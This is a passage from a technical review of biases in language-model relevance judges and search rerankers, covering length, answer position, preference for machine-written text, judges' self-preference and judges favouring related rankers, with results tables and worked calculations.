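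Human preference for longer responses varied greatly by language. In Hindi, annotators chose the longer response 85.6% of the time for relevance and 86.7% for overall quality. The judges chose it less often, by 8.2 points for relevance. In Spanish, annotators chose the longer response for relevance only 52.9% of the time, and the judges chose it 9.8 points more often. A researcher who assumed that people have no preference about length would have wrongly concluded that the judges were strongly biased towards long text in Hindi.

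The judges' excess preference for longer responses also depended on how much the lengths differed. For overall quality, it was −0.2 points when the two responses differed in length by less than 25% and +9.1 points when one was at least twice as long as the other. Longer responses usually differ in content too, so even this excess may partly reflect details that the judges valued more than the annotators did.

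Across all 12 judges, the average excess was smallest for relevance, at 1.4 points. That is mildly reassuring for search, but the average combines large positive and negative values, and the judges compared responses to instructions, not search results.

Thomas and colleagues provide more direct evidence on relevance judges. They checked whether the difference between their in-house GPT-4's grades and the assessors' changed with the length of the prompt, which varies mostly with the length of the document. Depending on the prompt's wording, the estimated effect at the median prompt length was a shift of −0.05 to +0.06 in the score, which they considered too small to matter in practice. The result covers only one model, from 2023, and a linear fit can miss a bias that raises some grades and lowers others, as Yu and colleagues' expansions did.

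First-stage embedding models tend to favor short passages, whereas most of these judges favor longer ones. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reviews evidence that embedding models give short passages disproportionately high scores, sometimes ranking them above passages that contain the answer. A language-model reranker biased against short passages could partly offset this, so removing its length bias might make the final ranking worse.

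There is less evidence on length bias in rerankers. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Cross-Lingual Retrieval* (2025) varied how much of each document rerankers received. RankZephyr, a listwise reranker, did best with 128 tokens per document and noticeably worse with 256, while pairwise rerankers based on Llama stayed stable or improved. This measures how well a reranker handles more text, not whether it ranks documents higher for being longer.

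### Where the answer stands in a document

A long document can also score badly because its answer comes late in the text. This differs from the position bias described earlier, which concerns the order of the candidates.

A model can learn from its training data to overlook answers that come late in a passage. Hofstätter, Lipani and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating the Position Bias of Transformer Models in Passage Re-Ranking*, found that answers in two popular datasets tended to come early. Three common rerankers trained on such data missed relevant text elsewhere in the passage, but this fault did not show on test passages with the same pattern. After the team corrected the training data, the rerankers performed equally well on test sets with and without the pattern. *Positional Bias in Long-Document Ranking* (2022) found a similar problem in standard collections of long documents, where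 models that read only the beginning performed well.

Newer rerankers have done much better. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025) grouped questions by where their answers begin in short Wikipedia passages, and used GPT-4o-mini to write questions about the beginning, middle or end of web texts of 500 to 1,024 words. These are some of the NDCG@10 scores:

| System | Short passages, answer in first 100 characters | Short passages, answer after 500 characters | Web texts, beginning | Web texts, middle | Web texts, end |
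|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.766 | 0.795 | 0.896 | 0.896 | 0.888 |
| text-embedding-3-large (OpenAI) | 0.852 | 0.711 | 0.861 | 0.838 | 0.821 |
| bge-reranker-v2-m3 | 0.935 | 0.945 | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.947 |
| bge-reranker-v2-gemma | 0.943 | 0.946 | 0.956 | 0.957 | 0.955 |

BM25 counts words wherever they occur, so the answer's position largely doesn't affect it. An embedding model compresses the whole document into one list of numbers without access to the query, and can lose information from later parts. A reranker processes the query and the document together, so its attention mechanism can connect the query directly to a sentence near the end, but only in documents that the first stage has found.

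The short passages in this test do not fully separate the effect of the answer's position from the effect of passage length. An answer can begin after character 500 only if the passage is longer than that, so a low score could mean that the model neglects late text or that it handles long text badly.

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position-Aware Heterogeneous Information Retrieval Benchmark*, separate the two by comparing answers only within documents of similar length. Their benchmark, PosIR, covers 31 subject areas in ten languages and records the exact text that answers each query. It sorts queries into four groups by the length of the document with the answer: up to 512 tokens, 1,024, 1,536 and 2,048. Within each group, it divides the queries again by the answer's relative position, from the first twentieth of the document to the last. The position sensitivity index then compares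 the best and worst of these 20 scores:

PSI = 1 − lowest score / highest score

If a model scores 0.80 where it does best and 0.60 where it does worst, its PSI is 0.25. The tests covered ten embedding models and no rerankers. These are the PSI values when queries and documents were in the same language:

| Model | Up to 512 tokens | Up to 1,024 | Up to 1,536 | Up to 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
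| Average of ten models | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| llama-embed-nemotron-8b | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| NV-Embed-v2 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

Most of the models did worse when the answer came later, but NV-Embed-v2 favoured answers near the end. PSI does not show whether a model favours earlier or later answers. It also tends to be higher for models that perform poorly overall. A gap of 0.10 between the best and worst positions gives a PSI of 0.14 if the best score is 0.70, but 0.33 if it is 0.30. NV-Embed-v2's overall NDCG@10 fell from 0.70 in the shortest group to 0.16 in the longest, so its absolute gap did not necessarily grow as much as its PSI.

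Researchers could use PosIR's design to test rerankers, but they would need to be careful with its data, because Zeng and colleagues kept a query only if two rerankers scored the document lower once the answer had been cut out. If those rerankers missed some late answers, the filter would have removed the queries that reveal this fault. The remaining answers are spread broadly over the documents, which suggests that the filter did not remove many late ones.

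The rerankers in these tests were trained to output a relevance score. General-purpose models that grade long documents from a prompt may behave differently. One could test this directly by placing the same self-contained paragraph at the beginning, middle and end of a document, keeping length and content constant, and comparing the grades.

### Which corrections suit ranking

**Length-matched comparison** restricts the analysis to documents of similar length, as PosIR does. It is a good way to test whether length explains a result, but it cannot produce a ranking, because a search engine must also rank short pages against long ones.

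**Regression on length** estimates how much a judge's grades change with length and subtracts the effect. The estimate has to be based on the difference between the judge's grades and human grades. Suppose human grades rise by 0.10 for every 100 extra words and the judge's rise by 0.15. For a document 400 words longer than another, the correction should subtract the excess of 0.05 per 100 words, or 0.20 in total. Subtracting the full 0.60 would also remove the credit that people give the longer document.

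Regression can show a bias against length that doesn't exist. A judge cannot overrate a document that deserves the top grade. If more long documents deserve that grade, a judge that makes random mistakes will underrate long documents more often, and the regression will treat this as bias. Corrections also may not transfer to other data, as the difference between Hindi and Spanish suggests. Singhal and colleagues' slope did transfer between TREC collections, but it corrected a fixed formula for matching words, and that formula's error was similar in all of them.

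**Splitting documents into equal passages** removes most differences in length before the model reads anything, and also limits how late an answer can come. *The Scope Hypothesis*, from the same work as Robertson's two explanations, describes splitting as the obvious response if long documents are really several short ones joined together. Combining the passage scores is difficult. If a document gets the score of its best passage, a long document has more chances to benefit from an error. A judge that wrongly accepts 10% of irrelevant passages will accept an irrelevant one-passage document 10% of the time, but an irrelevant ten-passage document 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰) if the errors are independent. Averaging the scores instead penalises a long document that has only one excellent passage.

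Splitting documents into passages therefore works best when the search system returns the passages themselves, as in retrieval-augmented generation, so their scores don't have to be combined. A cut can still separate an answer from the sentence that explains it, so neighbouring passages should overlap. For ranking whole documents, regression against human grades from the same collection is the better choice, if a length-matched comparison has first shown a bias to correct.

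## Preference for text written by language models

Some search models rank machine-written passages above human-written ones with the same meaning, a preference called *source bias*. *Self-preference* is a judge's narrower tendency to favour text written by itself or its own model family. A model can have one without the other. For example, a Gemini model that grades text by Gemini and GPT equally, but both above human text, shows source bias but no self-preference.

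The evidence covers three kinds of model. Embedding retrievers run the first search, trained rerankers such as monoT5 have learned from labelled examples, and prompted judges are general-purpose models that follow instructions such as UMBRELA's. Most research on source bias concerns embedding retrievers, while most research on self-preference concerns prompted judges that compare chatbot responses.

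### Rewriting human passages

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, had Llama 2 rewrite every document in two human-written collections: the 5,183 scientific abstracts in SciFact and 109,739 Wikipedia passages in NQ320K, a question-answering dataset. The model did not see the queries, so it could not tailor its text to them. Each rewrite kept the relevance label of its original. The team then searched both versions together and scored every ranking twice, counting only the human-written documents as relevant the first time and only the rewrites the second time. If H and M are the two scores, the measure of bias is

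Relative Δ = (H − M) / (½ × (H + M)) × 100%

A negative value means that the machine-written versions ranked higher. The retriever ANCE, for example, had an NDCG@1 of 0.153 for human text and 0.247 for rewrites, which gives −0.094/0.200, or −47%. These are the results on SciFact:

| Model | Type | Relative Δ, NDCG@1 | Relative Δ, NDCG@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Word matching | +23.9% | +6.8% |
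| ANCE | Embedding retriever | −47.0% | −14.2% |
| TAS-B | Embedding retriever | −45.3% | −9.7% |
| Contriever | Embedding retriever | −25.5% | −5.5% |
| MiniLM | Trained reranker | −42.2% | −6.8% |
| monoT5 | Trained reranker | −67.3% | −11.0% |

The two rerankers started from BM25's top 100, which slightly favoured human text, and reversed the preference. They also favoured rewrites by ChatGPT.

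A small preference can look large in the NDCG@1 column. Suppose a system always puts the two versions of the one relevant document in the top two places, with the rewrite first on 60% of queries. NDCG@1 is then 0.40 for human text and 0.60 for rewrites, a Relative Δ of −40%. NDCG@5 is 0.78 and 0.85, a Relative Δ of only −9%. NDCG depends only on rank order, so the system's scores for the two versions may be almost identical. When Dai and colleagues searched each version of the collection separately, the retrievers did about equally well on both.

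To check that the rewrites were fair substitutes, the team and some colleagues compared 50 pairs of documents from each collection without knowing which version was human-written. By majority vote, they judged the two versions equally relevant in 100% of SciFact pairs and 98% of NQ320K pairs, and equally well written in 86% and 90%. The remaining votes on writing were split almost evenly between the human and machine versions. On SciFact, though, fewer than half of the "equally well written" verdicts were unanimous, so a slight difference in quality could have gone unnoticed.

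### Predictable wording as the cause

*Perplexity* measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Dai and colleagues used its logarithm:

perplexity (log) = −(1/S) × Σ log p(word | the other words)

where S is the number of words or word parts. Language models tend to choose likely words, so their text usually has low perplexity. Dai and colleagues found this in their rewrites and suggested that such text is easier for retrievers to match.

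Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested in *Perplexity Trap* whether low perplexity causes high relevance scores. They had Llama 2 rewrite documents at several settings of *temperature*, which controls how often the model picks less likely words. Lower temperatures gave lower perplexity and higher scores from ANCE, and the correlation between perplexity and score was below −0.8 on all three datasets. Llama 2 wrote every version, so authorship alone cannot explain the trend. But the correlation is between averages for each temperature, which can move together even if perplexity rarely determines which of two documents scores higher.

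The team also estimated the size of the effect with a two-stage regression. Because a document's source has only two values, human or machine, the method amounts to a division:

effect = (rewrites' average score − originals' average score) / (rewrites' average perplexity − originals' average perplexity)

Wang and colleagues estimated the effect of perplexity on retrievers' scores by dividing the change in score after rewriting by the change in perplexity. For example, if rewrites score 0.2 higher and their perplexity is 0.5 lower, the estimated effect is −0.4 per unit of perplexity. Ten of the 18 estimates, which covered six retrievers on three datasets, were statistically significant, and all ten were negative. However, the method is valid only if rewriting affects scores through perplexity alone. Rewriting also changes a text's length and word choice, and the method attributes any effect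 of these changes to perplexity.

The effect may have a mathematical explanation. Retrievers usually start as language models trained to predict missing words, and a second round of training teaches them to match queries with passages. Each round reduces a loss, and the loss's *gradient* is the direction in which changing the numbers that represent a passage would alter the loss most. Under simplifying assumptions, Wang and colleagues prove that the two gradients point in the same direction for every word, though their sizes may differ. A change that makes a passage more predictable therefore also raises its relevance score. One assumption is that relevance training preserves the model's original link between numbers and words.

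### Relevance training as the cause

Two studies from 2026 trace the preference to relevance training itself. Many embedding retrievers first learn from unlabelled text, then from queries with labelled passages. The labelled data usually come from MS MARCO, the collection whose passages the Deep Learning tracks also use. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, measured four retrievers before and after training on MS MARCO. These are the values of Relative Δ for NDCG@1:

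| Retriever | SciFact, before | SciFact, after | NQ320K, before | NQ320K, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | +19.9% | −25.5% | +17.7% | −22.6% |
| E5 | −117.2% | −37.7% | +51.0% | −17.2% |
| AugTriever Hybrid TQGen+ | −11.3% | −75.9% | −95.6% | +7.4% |
| AugTriever Hybrid All | +8.4% | −71.4% | −91.3% | −5.3% |

Before training on MS MARCO, the retrievers had no common preference. Afterwards, seven of the eight results favoured machine-written text. Xion and Nejdl conclude that this training consistently moves retrievers towards such text, but three of the eight results moved the other way. Some of the percentages are also based on few queries. On SciFact, for example, the trained AugTriever Hybrid TQGen+ put a relevant human document first for about nine of the 300 queries and a relevant rewrite first for about 20.

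Changing only who wrote the training passages had a clearer effect. Contriever's Relative Δ was +96.4% when it trained on the human-written NQ320K passages and −49.7% when it trained on Llama 2's rewrites of them. The other three retrievers also moved towards machine text, although one still preferred human text. The training and test queries share a collection, so the retrievers may have learned to favour particular passages as well as a style. If the effect comes from style, retrievers will learn a stronger preference for machine text as more of it enters their training data.

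*Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* compared 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. It measured preference as the share of human-written text in the top five results minus the share of machine-written text, with higher ranks weighted more. All five retrievers trained mainly with relevance supervision favoured machine text on all 14 datasets, while the other eight had mixed preferences. Training SimCSE, one of those eight, on MS MARCO changed its score on that collection from +0.384, a preference for human text, to −0.053, a preference for machine text.

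The study also proposes a mechanism. Passages that people labelled relevant in MS MARCO have lower perplexity than the rest, and slightly rarer words. Machine rewrites differ from their originals in the same two ways. During training, a retriever learns to give relevant passages higher scores than *negatives*, the passages it should rank lower. The ideal score for this task is, apart from a constant for each query,

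score = log(probability of the passage among relevant ones / its probability among negatives)

Any feature that is more common among relevant passages therefore raises the score, even if it has nothing to do with the query. Suppose 60% of relevant passages and 40% of negatives have a fluent style, whatever their content. Fluency then adds log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 to the score, and its absence subtracts the same amount. A fluent rewrite therefore scores 0.81 higher than a less fluent original with the same answer.

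If this is right, a retriever should learn less bias when relevant passages and negatives have a similar style. The study tested this by training retrievers on MS MARCO with different negatives. A retriever whose negatives were passages relevant to other queries had an average preference of −0.023. Adding negatives from a search of the whole collection gave −0.097, and using only those negatives gave −0.109. The first retriever also ranked passages less accurately than the other two. The negatives differed in difficulty as well as style, and the study calls relevance training a plausible contributor to source bias, not its only cause.

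### Telling the explanations apart

The two explanations overlap, since a retriever could learn from its training labels to favour low-perplexity text. They differ in where the preference comes from. If retrievers inherit it from learning to predict words, it should exist before relevance training, and the more predictable of two versions of a text should usually rank higher. If it comes from the labels, it should change with the training data.

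The mixed preferences before relevance training are evidence against the bias being inherited. Xion and Nejdl also tested individual pairs by measuring perplexity with the retriever's own network. If predictability determined the scores, the version with lower perplexity should score higher in well over half of the pairs. For Contriever on SciFact, this happened in 42% of pairs before MS MARCO training and 46% afterwards. But to measure perplexity, they had to attach a word-predicting layer from the original language model to a network that had since changed. A poor fit between the two would add noise and push these percentages towards 50%.

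The other 2026 study found correlations of −0.033 to −0.021 between perplexity and relevance scores, over 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents. Perplexity accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores. This is weak evidence against the perplexity explanation, because most of the variation comes from what the documents are about, and a small effect could still determine which of two versions of the same document scores higher.

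The rewritten NQ320K data also raise a problem for the proposed mechanism. If Xion and Nejdl's negatives came from the same collection as the relevant passages, as their set-up suggests, a machine wrote both, and the retrievers could not have learned to tell them apart by style. Yet the retrievers' preference still shifted towards machine-written text. Familiarity with the style of the training text would explain this shift better.

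An experiment could separate these possibilities by having a model rewrite only the negatives in MS MARCO, then training a retriever on the result. If the preference comes from the contrast between relevant passages and negatives, it should reverse, because the style of model-written text would now indicate irrelevance. If it is instead an inherited preference for predictable text, it should largely remain.

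### Two corrections for retrievers

Wang and colleagues correct each score by subtracting the estimated effect of perplexity:

corrected score = score − effect × perplexity

Suppose the effect is −0.5, and a retriever gives a rewrite with a perplexity of 2.0 a score of 10.4 and its original, with a perplexity of 2.8, a score of 10.0. The corrected scores are 10.4 + 1.0 and 10.0 + 1.4, so the two versions tie at 11.4. The team estimated the effect from 128 training samples from the 2019 Deep Learning data, and the retriever needed no further training. These are some of the values of Relative Δ for NDCG@3, before and after the correction:

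| Retriever | 2019 track | TREC-COVID (biomedical) | SCIDOCS (scientific) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −24% → +6% | −40% → −18% | −3% → +29% |
| ANCE | −21% → +35% | −34% → −2% | −2% → +26% |
| TAS-B | −49% → −10% | −73% → −37% | −2% → +23% |
| Contriever | −22% → −5% | −62% → −31% | −7% → +2% |

The correction left much of the bias in place on TREC-COVID but created a new bias towards human text on SCIDOCS, where there had been little bias to correct. A single estimate from web passages evidently does not suit every collection. Ranking quality usually fell by less than two points out of 100, but BERT lost almost eight on TREC-COVID.

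*Relevance Supervision* instead removes a direction from the numbers that represent each passage. Subtracting the numbers for a human-written passage from those for its rewrite gives a difference, and the average difference over many pairs points from human to machine style. If v is a passage's list of numbers and n is that direction, scaled to length 1, the corrected list is

v′ = v − (v · n) n

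For a passage at (3, 4) and a style direction of (1, 0), this gives (0, 4). The passage loses its position along that direction and keeps everything else. With a direction estimated from 1,100 pairs in other datasets, the average preference over five test datasets fell to 10% of its original size for ANCE, to about half for RetroMAE and coCondenser, and to about two thirds for TAS-B and DRAGON. Removing the style direction also reduced the preference for rewrites by the newer model Qwen3-32B in 23 of 25 tests.

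This success is weak evidence about the cause, since removing the difference between human and machine text should reduce the preference whatever its source. The direction from human to machine text also partly matches the direction from irrelevant to relevant passages in MS MARCO, which is more specific evidence.

### A prompted judge without the preference

Balog and colleagues found no source bias in a prompted relevance judge. They sampled 4,000 query-passage pairs, 500 at each of NIST's four grades from each of the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning datasets. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the passages with the prompt Dai and colleagues had used. Gemini 1.5 Pro then graded the originals and the rewrites, one at a time, with the UMBRELA prompt. The grades did not shift upwards, and the rewrites received slightly more low grades than the originals.

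In a second test, the team ranked passages by their human grades, had Gemini 1.5 Pro grade them, and calculated NDCG@10 from its labels. They then replaced the text of every passage with its rewrite and repeated the grading. If the judge had strongly favoured machine text, the second score should have been clearly higher:

| Data | Original text | Rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.883 | 0.868 |
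| 2020 | 0.818 | 0.825 |

Neither difference was statistically significant. The judge and the rewriter belong to the same model family, so the experiment also provides no evidence that the judge favors text from its own family.

These tests could have missed a small preference. Balog and colleagues did not have people check their rewrites, relying instead on the check by Dai and colleagues, who had used other models on other documents. If some rewrites lost part of the answer, they deserved lower grades, which could have cancelled a slight preference for their style. The tests also used only four grades, and a preference too weak to move a passage from a 1 to a 2 could still decide a direct comparison between the original and the rewrite.

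The results for trained rerankers conflict. Balog and colleagues also scored the 4,000 pairs with RankT5, a reranker built on an 11-billion-parameter model. Rewriting barely changed the score for most pairs, and increases and decreases balanced out among the rest. This differs from the strong preference found in MiniLM and monoT5. The two experiments used different rerankers, rewriters and documents, so a natural next step would be to run all three rerankers on both sets of rewrites.

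### Does better writing explain source bias?

A clearer passage may deserve its higher rank. On NIST's scale, rewording an unclear answer to make it clear could raise a passage's grade from 2 to 3. A preference for good writing is a bias only when it is larger than the wording's effect on how well the passage answers the query.

Differences between rewriters offer some evidence against this explanation. Wang and colleagues also mixed SciFact with rewrites by four models. Averaged over six retrievers, Relative Δ for NDCG@3 before any correction was −13.6% for Llama 2's rewrites, −11.3% for GPT-3.5's, −7.4% for Mistral's and −4.4% for GPT-4's. If retrievers rewarded good writing, the preference should be largest for GPT-4, the strongest of these models, but it was smallest. The pattern is only suggestive, because the models may also have changed the text to different degrees.

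Length is another possible explanation, since embedding models tend to favour short passages and the rewrites were often shorter than the originals. *Relevance Supervision* tested this by lengthening the rewrites without changing their meaning. The size of the preference changed, but retrievers with relevance training still favoured machine text when it was longer than the original.

Comparing models with people is a more direct way to control for quality. In *AI–AI Bias* (PNAS, 2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues had language models choose between products, academic papers and films based on descriptions written by people or by models. The models tended to choose items described by a model, and did so more than human participants did. If this were only because the model-written descriptions were better, people should have preferred them about as strongly. However, persuasive wording may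 matter more when choosing what to buy, read or watch than when grading relevance on a fixed scale.

### Preference for a judge's own text

The best-known early evidence of self-preference is in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024). Language models evaluating text summaries favoured their own and could also distinguish them from other summaries. When further training changed a model's ability to recognise its own text, its self-preference changed in the same direction, which suggests that recognition causes the preference. Predictability could also contribute, because a model's own text consists of words to which it assigns high probability. A judge that favours predictable text would therefore favour its own even without recognising it.

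The largest recent figure comes from *Self-Preference of AI Judges* (Arena, 30 September 2026). Arena ranks models by people's votes on pairs of responses, and its study reports that judges chose their own responses 70% more often than people chose them. The increase is relative, so if people chose a model's responses 40% of the time, the model would choose them 68% of the time. Because both responses in a pair are machine-written, a general preference for machine text cannot explain the gap. Comparing judges with human voters controls for quality as people see it, but a judge might also notice errors that voters miss.

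A good model that prefers its own answers may just be right, so tests for self-preference need to control for answer quality. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Beyond the Surface*, note that comparing a judge's scores for its own and others' responses mixes self-preference with quality. They use reference judgments as a stand-in for the responses' true quality. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, note that most earlier studies used subjective tasks, which makes it hard to tell a harmful preference from a justified one.

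Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that, on tasks with right answers, some apparent self-preference arises on questions the judge itself got wrong. A model that cannot solve a problem may also be unable to recognise the right solution. If it chooses its own wrong answer over a right one 40% of the time, but chooses another model's wrong answer 38% of the time, only two percentage points are self-preference and the rest is poor judgment. They propose a baseline for separating the two, and estimate that doing so could reduce measurement error by 89.6%.

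In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) controlled for quality by comparing answers that were about equally good. They collected answers from 20 models to 100 questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10 on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the team treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25. In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 (9.25) and Kimi K2 Thinking (9.375) both recommended cleaning a showerhead with a bag of vinegar. The team measured self-preference as the rate at which a judge picks its own answer from these pairs, minus a baseline from comparisons that exclude its own answers. To rule out judges that merely guess, they kept only models that picked the better answer at least 80% of the time when the difference in quality was large.

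Yang and colleagues found that more capable models often had no less self-preference than weaker ones, and sometimes had more. Noise in the quality scores may partly explain this pattern. The two scoring models differed by more than 0.25 on over half of the answers. Suppose a strong model's answers usually deserve a 9 and a weak model's an 8, but one answer from each receives 8.5. The strong model's answer is more likely to have been scored too low and the weak model's too high, so a strong judge that prefers its own answer may be right. In a check on deliberately difficult cases, human experts agreed with the scores 79.8% of the time on whether two answers were equally good, so some answers scored as equal may have differed in quality.

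In the same study, having judges compare answers on separate qualities instead of overall reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. This only requires changing the prompt. UMBRELA's prompt already does something similar for single passages.

Other recent tests found little self-preference. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested four models on revising text, including their own, to follow instructions whose fulfilment could be checked, and found weak or no self-preference. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that judges favoured stories from their own model family only slightly. The preference may be smaller when a task has checkable requirements, but that would not explain Garg's result, since stories have none.

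None of these studies of self-preference graded passages for relevance to a query. A suitable test would have two models rewrite the same passages and then grade both sets. For example, the average grades might be:

| | Text by model A | Text by model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| Judge B | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

Both judges grade A's text higher, so it may really be better. If the judges otherwise value the same qualities, any real difference in quality adds equally to A's lead under each judge. Subtracting one lead from the other cancels this difference and leaves 0.2, the two judges' combined self-preference. Grading the human originals as well would measure source bias in the same experiment.

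## Preference for search systems that resemble the judge

A judge with no preference for machine-written text can still favour the systems that find the text. *Related-ranker bias* is a judge's overrating of search systems that rank with the same model or a similar one. Lenient judges overrate most systems, so the bias is only the extra amount that related systems receive:

bias = (judge's score − human score) for a related system − (judge's score − human score) for an unrelated one

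Suppose human labels give two systems an NDCG@10 of 0.70 each. If the judge's labels give 0.90 to the system related to the judge and 0.85 to the other, the bias is 0.05.

In the extreme case, called *circularity*, the same signal both builds a search system and scores it. *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (Dietz, 2026) gives the example of defining BM25's top 20 results as the relevant documents. BM25 would then get a perfect score, even if its results were bad.

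### From shared errors to inflated scores

The case for expecting related-ranker bias rests on three premises and a conclusion:

1. A reranker and a relevance judge make the same prediction, which is how relevant a passage is to a query.
2. Similar models make similar errors.
3. When a reranker and a judge make the same error, the judge counts it as a success.
4. The judge therefore overrates the related reranker.

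There is good evidence that relevance judging and reranking are the same task. As described earlier, existing rerankers can match UMBRELA as judges in many comparisons, and UMBRELA's grades also work well for reranking, as shown below.

The largest study of shared errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), used tasks other than relevance judging. It measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong pick the same wrong answer. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 2 to 7 percentage points more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies, so choosing a judge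 from another company may not remove much of the overlap.

These figures probably overstate how alike the models are. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, and if the answer key is wrong, good models will be marked wrong for agreeing on the right answer. A third dataset, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions, is closer to relevance grading. The models' errors there had an average correlation of about 0.65. But Kim and colleagues compared all the models with the same human rating for each pair, so an unusual rating makes them all look wrong in the same direction. For relevance itself, Meng and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Fröbe, Parry and colleagues whose title states its finding: *Large Language Model Relevance Assessors Agree With One Another More Than With Human Assessors*.

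The effect of shared errors on scores is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a judge answers 100 four-option questions, gets 80 right, and then marks three systems by comparing their answers with its own:

| System | Questions it gets right | Right answers shared with the judge | Wrong answers shared with the judge | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 70 | 65 | 5 | 70 |
| Related | 70 | 65 | 12 | 77 |
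| Better than the judge | 90 | 76 | 4 | 80 |

The related system gains seven points over an equally good one because it repeats more of the judge's mistakes. The best system loses ten points because the judge marks 14 of its correct answers as wrong. Kim and colleagues found both effects in real models. Judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underestimated the accuracy of stronger ones.

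A reranker and a judge based on the same model can overrate the same passage. For example, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave a 2 to a passage explaining that the name Fatima means "baby's nurse", while NIST's assessor gave it a 0. A reranker based on Sonnet would probably rank that passage high, and Sonnet as a judge would then give the reranker a higher score for it.

### Rankings built from human labels

Balog and colleagues were the first to test for this bias directly. They reranked BM25's top 100 passages for the 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning queries with seven model rankers and compared these with *oracle* rankings, which sort the passages by NIST's labels. They then damaged the perfect oracle ranking by swapping passages near the top with passages near the bottom. Passages without a human label were removed from every ranking. These are some of the NDCG@10 scores under NIST's labels and those of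 Gemini 1.5 Pro, which used the UMBRELA prompt:

| Ranking | NIST, 2019 | Gemini, 2019 | Change | NIST, 2020 | Gemini, 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 | +0.206 | 0.483 | 0.719 | +0.236 |
| RankT5 | 0.731 | 0.916 | +0.185 | 0.696 | 0.899 | +0.203 |
| FLAN-UL2, pairwise | 0.734 | 0.928 | +0.194 | 0.718 | 0.917 | +0.199 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, pairwise | 0.747 | 0.947 | +0.200 | 0.699 | 0.933 | +0.234 |
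| Oracle, perfect | 0.892 | 0.864 | −0.028 | 0.871 | 0.824 | −0.047 |
| Oracle, best and worst swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 | +0.033 | 0.764 | 0.776 | +0.012 |
| Oracle, two best and two worst swapped | 0.713 | 0.783 | +0.070 | 0.672 | 0.746 | +0.074 |

The perfect oracle and the three oracles with a single swap ranked above every model ranker under NIST's labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked every model ranker above every oracle. Gemini 1.0 Pro and 1.5 Flash gave nearly the same result, with some near-ties in 2019 between the perfect oracle and the weakest model rankers. Balog and colleagues conclude that the judges have a "clear and substantial bias" towards rankers based on language models.

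The reversal alone does not establish this, because the same labels were used to produce and score the oracle rankings. If an assessor wrongly gives a passage a 3, the oracle puts it at the top and gets full credit, even though any other judge, human or machine, may disagree with that label.

Suppose 20 of 100 candidates are truly relevant, and each of two assessors accepts 80% of the relevant passages and 10% of the irrelevant ones, with independent errors. The first assessor accepts 16 relevant and 8 irrelevant passages. An oracle fills its top ten at random from these 24, while a good reranker fills its top ten with passages that are 90% relevant. The assessors would, on average, accept these shares of each top ten:

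| Ranking | First assessor | Second assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle from the first assessor's labels | 100% | 57% |
| Reranker | 73% | 73% |

The second assessor reverses the order without any preference for rerankers.

The changes in the table of real scores fit this explanation. Gemini 1.5 Pro raised BM25's score about as much as it raised Gemini 1.5 Flash's, although BM25 uses no language model. Only the oracles gained little, as one would expect if their human scores were already inflated. However, BM25 had more room to rise, so the similar gains do not rule out a bias.

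Parry and colleagues treated annotators as rerankers. Under NIST's labels, these annotators scored only about as well as the best models, which also suggests that the oracles' lead is partly artificial. A direct test would use those annotators' labels to score Balog and colleagues' oracles and rerankers. If the oracles kept their lead, Gemini's reversal would be much stronger evidence of bias.

Comparing two model rankers avoids the problem with oracles. On the 2020 data, FLAN-UL2 scored slightly higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash under NIST's labels, but Flash scored higher under the labels of all three Gemini judges. By the formula above, with FLAN-UL2 as the less closely related system, the bias was between 0.00 and 0.03 in 2019 and between 0.04 and 0.05 in 2020. It was largest in both years when Gemini 1.5 Flash judged its own ranking. Flash's lead was statistically significant in both years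 under Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels, while NIST's labels showed no significant difference. These results suggest that the Gemini judges modestly favor a ranker from their own family. But the two years had only 43 and 54 queries, so Flash could also be slightly better than NIST's labels indicate.

### Rerankers that grade one another

Meng and colleagues tested whether rerankers favour their own rankings when they act as judges. They used three sizes of monoT5, two of RankLLaMA and three of the reasoning model Rank1. Each of the eight models reranked BM25's top 1,000 passages. Each then judged all eight reranked lists and BM25's original list by mean average precision (MAP), which rewards placing relevant passages ahead of irrelevant ones.

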